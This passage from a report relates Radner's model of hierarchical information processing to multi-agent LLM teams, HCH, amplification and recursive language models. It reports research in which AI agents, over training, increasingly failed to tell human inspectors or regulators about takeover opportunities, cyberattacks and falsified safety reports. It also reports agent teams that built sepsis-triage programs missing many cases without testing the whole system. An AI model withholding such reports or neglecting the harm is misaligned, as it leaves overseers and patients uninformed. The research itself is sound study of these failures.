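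Two tiers could cut the number of reports that must be read in sequence from 99 to about 20. If each of 99 helpers sends the lead one report, the lead has to read all 99. With 12 sub-leads, each sub-lead reads seven or eight reports, and the lead then reads 12. Agents do not always form such tiers, since the team on the other task was flat, perhaps because not every task requires one agent to read everything.

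### Can a team beat one well-informed agent?

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a team of agents cannot make better decisions than one ideal decision maker with the same information. Let H be everything the team learns from outside, such as documents and test results, and let M be the messages that reach the agent who makes the final decision. The team produces M from H, possibly with some randomness that carries no information about the right answer. Someone who has H could therefore produce M in the same way and then follow the team's rule. The ideal decision maker can always do this, or do something better. If V is the smallest expected loss that a decision maker can achieve, then

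V(M) ≥ V(H)

Adding a planner or critic cannot overcome this limit unless the new agent brings in new evidence, for instance by running a test. Ao and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy is lost when a summary replaces the evidence. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of rain at 90% on half of all days and at 60% on the other half, but every summary reads "rain is likely". A forecaster who sees only the summary should always answer 75%. That is 15 points away from the best forecast the full evidence allows each day, which raises the average squared error by 0.15², or 0.0225.

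The theorem is consistent with Radner's model, because the theorem's ideal decision maker uses all the information at once, while Radner's processors need time to read it. A single processor adding 64 numbers gets the same total as a tree of eight processors, but takes 64 units of time instead of 11. Delegation loses no accuracy here, because a subtotal contains everything the next processor needs. But if the answer is due after 11 units, the single processor has read only 11 numbers. It then has less information than the tree, so the theorem does not apply to the comparison. Ao and colleagues build on Radner's earlier team theory, which also leaves out delay.

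The theorem sets a limit for an ideal decision maker, and a real agent may fall well short of that limit. A team can therefore beat a real agent without any new evidence, because it does more thinking. The Avalon results suggest that this happens often. On the 11 benchmarks where the team of eight beat a single agent, the single agent made up about four-fifths of the gap when it was given as many tokens as the team used.

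### Reports that never arrive

Radner assumed that every report is faithful. Zarov and colleagues tested whether Avalon's agents would report problems to humans outside the team, using three simulated scenarios with 30 runs at each stage of training.

In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which they raised a concern with an independent inspector fell from 100% at training step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onward. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They refused, but the share of runs in which anyone told the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero. In the third, at least 99% of the agents refused to sign a falsified safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then rose to 53% by the end of training.

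The agents usually recognized what was wrong, so a failure to notice does not fully explain the missing reports. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the decline occurred because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this. The scenarios also do not show that specialists withhold information from their CEO. But they matter for any organization with a human at the top, because a person who receives no report may assume there is nothing to report.

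Teams can also fail to discover a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

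With Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Anthropic models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice the harm, and less likely to try to fix the harm when they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for whether agents tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

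In Radner's terms, a manager cannot establish that a program is safe by combining separate reports. Eight coders can each report truthfully that their own part works, yet the whole program may still miss sick patients. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part. Reviews of each coder's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly.

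## What does the model say about HCH?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary hierarchy in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

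Christiano offers HCH as a precise standard for a person's "enlightened judgment", which is roughly what the person would conclude with a vast amount of help. Nobody can build HCH, but AI developers could try to approximate it. They can easily record what people do in ten minutes, but not in ten years. If many ten-minute steps add up to an excellent answer, a system trained on such steps might become far more capable than a human while still reasoning in steps a human would take.

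In both HCH and Radner's hierarchies, many limited workers divide a problem and pass their results up a tree. Christiano's post does not mention Radner, and he is not known to have drawn on Radner's work elsewhere. This report compares the two without claiming that Radner influenced HCH.

The definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that anyone does any work. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, so does every copy. Christiano accepts that the definition doesn't determine a unique answer when the chain of questions never ends. A usable version therefore needs questions that get smaller, or a limit on the number of levels.

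### A tree of 5,461 people

An example with invented numbers shows how much time such a tree would take. Each person splits a question into four parts and passes each part to a different person, through six levels of delegation. Reading and splitting a question takes 5 minutes, and so does reading each answer. The people at the bottom answer their questions directly, also in 5 minutes.

The tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461 people. The 4,096 at the bottom work for 5 minutes each, and the other 1,365 work for 25 minutes each, so the total labour is about 910 hours. But everyone at the same level works at the same time:

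delay = 6 × (5 + 4 × 5) + 5 = 155 minutes

This is about 2.6 hours. A seventh level would quadruple the number of questions at the bottom and add only 25 minutes. As in Radner's model, the delay grows slowly with the size of the problem, but without limit.

The same arithmetic shows how finely each person should split a question. If there are M questions at the bottom and each person above them asks b subquestions, the delay is 5 + 5(b + 1) × log_b(M) minutes. For 4,096 bottom questions, this gives:

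| Subquestions per person | Levels of delegation | People | Labour (hours) | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8,191 | 1,365 | 185 |
| 4 | 6 | 5,461 | 910 | 155 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,681 | 780 | 185 |
| 16 | 3 | 4,369 | 728 | 260 |
| 64 | 2 | 4,161 | 693 | 655 |

Wider trees need less labour, but the answers queue up at each desk. Narrower trees have short queues but more levels.

Radner's reduced tree would be faster still if everyone knew the 4,096 questions in advance and could combine the answers as easily as numbers. At 5 minutes per item, 2,048 people would finish in 65 minutes. The reduced tree is fast because a subordinate can take over the superior's job, which isn't possible in HCH because only the person who split a question knows how the answers fit together.

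The delay of 2.6 hours also depends on each person being able to ask all four subquestions at once, before learning the answer to any of them. If each subquestion depends on the answer to the previous one, only one person in the tree is working at any moment, and the delay equals the total labour of 910 hours, or 38 days.

In a comment on the post, Christiano guessed that a larger tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also refer each other to copies who had already worked on part of the problem. The tree would have ten levels, and each person would have ten subquestions and a day to think. That comes to about 1.1 billion people, who could finish in ten days. Christiano added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. A commenter objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

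### Amplification and distillation

Amplification and distillation replace the tree with a series of AI models. Developers first train a model to answer questions as a person would if given 5 minutes. In the amplification step, a human splits a question into four parts, asks the model each part and combines its answers. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The process then repeats with the new model.

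Each round needs only one human and four model calls per question and adds one level to the tree that the model imitates. After six rounds, a single call to the latest model replaces all 5,461 people.

The work moves into training. If each model needs 10,000 examples, the starting model requires 833 hours of human work and the six rounds require 25,000 hours. This is as much labour as asking the full tree about 28 questions. After training, each question takes only one call.

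The drawback is approximation error, because each model imitates the previous group imperfectly and the next human relies on its answers. Christiano points out that a system trained this way to predict the human's answers cannot be more capable than the prediction method behind it, and suspects it would be less capable.

### What a short answer leaves out

In both models, individuals are limited and share the same aims. But Radner's items exist before the work begins, while the members of HCH must invent their own subquestions. Reports in Radner's model also lose nothing that matters, whereas a short answer in HCH may omit what the reader needed.

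The research group Ought studied this problem under the name "factored cognition", which means solving a complex problem by splitting it into small tasks that people can do without knowing the whole. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews, make a true or false claim about each, and support it with subclaims and short quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each assessed one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step did.

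Ought analysed 49 of these trees, with 2,722 judgments. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations and 69% when the tree included subclaims. These figures are favourable because Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the data. With other thresholds, accuracy for the largest trees ranged from 55% to 67%, and the results do not show whether the extra level helped.

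The mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. The evidence of their real age was scattered through the review and no short quotation could convey it, so each judge could reason well and still approve the claim.

Ought's earlier experiment, Relay, tested a chain of people. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns. Each player saw only the problem and the notes and code from earlier turns. The players solved four problems in 48 hours of work, which averages 72 minutes for each of the 40 problems attempted. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that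 Relay is probably less efficient than working alone for inexperienced players, who might learn with practice to divide problems and coordinate their work.

Part of the difficulty was the time players spent reading, which Radner's model accounts for. If each player spends 6 of their 10 minutes catching up, a 40-minute problem takes ten turns, or 100 minutes. If catching up takes all 10 minutes, adding players doesn't help, and one participant recalled documents that took that long to read. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed to solve a problem, probably because none of them found a one-line bug.

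Relay is weak evidence about HCH, because its players worked one after another and were different people. Ought (2018) noted that Relay did not enforce a recursive structure of questions and answers.

### Errors that copies share

A tree's reliability depends on how it combines the answers. Suppose each of the 5,461 people has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake. If the task is a proof in which every part must be right, the whole tree succeeds only 0.4% of the time. If the task is to choose the best of 4,096 options, only the comparisons that involve the best option matter. There are at most 18 of these, so with a 0.1% chance of error in each, the tree chooses the best option at least 98% of the time. Schulte and Grüner found the same effect in the reduced tree.

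Repeating each job could rescue the proof. With three people on each job and a majority vote, the tree succeeds 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. But copies of one person may all make the same mistake, in which case the success rate stays at 0.4% despite three times the labour. Some copies could criticise the others' work, but they would have trouble finding a mistake they are all inclined to make.

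### Wentworth's objection and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" and expects it to fail as real bureaucracies do. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he argues that companies already have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, but mostly cannot. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a legal expert would alone. He also cites a participant's account of Relay, in which progress rarely accumulated until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

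Wei Dai replied in the comments that HCH avoids two causes of failure in real organizations, because its members all have the same values and extra coordinators cost nothing. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, added that developers would have to establish only once how the members work together, since one model plays every role, whereas human organizations have to teach each employee. Shah also pointed out that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would imitate a bureaucracy of about 2^100 members, far larger than any that humans have tried.

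Wentworth accepted the point about teaching. On shared values, Wentworth answered that people at startups of about 20 mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems. And if coordinators were the main bottleneck, firms would presumably spend much more on them than they do.

Radner's model can address the parts of this dispute that concern cost:

- **Shared values:** Radner's managers and the agents in the Avalon-M1 teams also share their aims, yet they still spend time on reports and coordination. Wentworth is therefore right that shared values do not remove these costs.
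- **Cheap coordinators:** Free staff can cut the delay only to a minimum, but that minimum is low. With the times used above, a tree with two subquestions per person and 100 levels would need about 25 hours. Cost is thus a poor reason to reject HCH as an ideal, although it matters for any real approximation.

Wentworth's main objection is that people rarely find good ways to divide a new problem. Radner's model cannot test this because it assumes a task that divides perfectly. It also doesn't cover Wentworth's point that someone who can't tell an expert from a convincing fake can't delegate that judgment either, because choosing whom to trust with it requires the same judgment.

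Wentworth also worries that a large tree would select persuasive answers over correct ones, even if everyone in it means well. Suppose one bottom answer in 1,000 is wrong but so persuasive that every reader prefers it. One person produces such an answer 0.1% of the time, but a tree that chooses among 4,096 answers will have at least one 98% of the time, and its readers will pass one to the top. Schulte and Grüner's result that larger trees choose better does not apply, because they assume that each comparison favours the better option.

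### Knowledge that has to be in one mind

The researcher Steven Byrnes draws a related objection from engineering experience. Byrnes argues that ten people can design a better product than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. Replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser would not think of it.

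If each of the 5,461 people needs two hours of background reading, the tree requires almost 11,000 additional hours of labour. If they are all copies of one person, that person could do the reading before being copied, and it would take two hours in total.

The harder part of the objection is that nobody knows in advance which knowledge will matter. Byrnes compares a mind to a meeting where many specialists listen, ready to speak when something relevant comes up. In factored cognition, each specialist presents a report and leaves. A tree could make up for this by checking every pair of facts (1,000 facts make only 499,500 pairs), but only if people can write the facts down and recognise the connection from two of them alone.

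*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that, in one sense, every problem a computer can solve divides into subproblems. It studies a language model that can call itself on a subproblem and receives only the answer. To find out what one memory cell contains after step 1,000 of a computation, the model can call itself on questions about step 999, and so on back to the start. Besides the answers it receives, each call needs to hold only the original problem, a step number and a position. The step number takes little memory, since 20 binary digits are enough to count a million steps.

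However, there can be as many levels as steps. At 25 minutes per level, a million levels would take people about 48 years. The theorem also assumes that someone already knows the procedure for solving the problem. Byrnes's engineers have to discover one, so the theorem does not answer the objection.

### Language models that call themselves

Recent experiments with recursive language models test whether AI can find useful ways to divide a task on its own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is that a call works in its own context and returns only its answer. The members of HCH communicate in the same way.

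Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long text outside the model's context. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on as many of them as it likes. In their tests, GPT-5 delegated to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-Coder called itself. One benchmark, OOLONG, requires a model to label almost every entry in a long list and combine the labels. A harder version requires it to consider almost every pair of entries. The scores, in percent, were:

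| Task and model | Model alone | Code, no calls | 1 level of calls | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Entries, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Delegation helped both models, but further levels of it helped only GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding errors, which recur when its sub-calls also write code. The sub-calls are copies of the model, so they share this weakness and can't make up for it. GPT-5's gain on pairs suggests that a tree can find some of the connections Byrnes worries about, although the test had only 20 questions and each specified the kind of pair to look for.

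Another of their tests isolates the problem of finding a good division. On a set of long reasoning problems in mathematics, GPT-5.2 scored 26% alone. When it could delegate but had to choose its own subproblems, its score fell to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32%. The same pattern appeared in computer science, with scores of 40%, 11% and 46%. This supports Wentworth's view that finding good divisions is the bottleneck, at least for that model. But models can learn to delegate better. Training on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved a small model's scores by a median of 28%.

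Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of these experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found no benefit from a second level. Without delegation, both models always found a phrase in a long text. With two levels, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 70% and Kimi's to 90%. On OOLONG, one level of calls reduced Kimi's score from 87% to 60%, and a second reduced it to 55%. DeepSeek's score rose from zero to 42% with one level and fell to 34% with two, but it scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Wang ran each test once, on 20 questions.

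In one failure, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text. With two levels of delegation, it instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which describe especially stable atomic nuclei. This correctly answered a different question, which someone who hadn't seen the text might well ask.

Delegation also slowed DeepSeek on the search task, raising the average time from 3.6 seconds to 89 with one level of calls and 345 with two. These figures do not test Radner's prediction about parallel work, because in the software that Zhang and colleagues built, which Wang also used, each call waits for the previous one to finish, as in the tree that takes 38 days instead of 2.6 hours.
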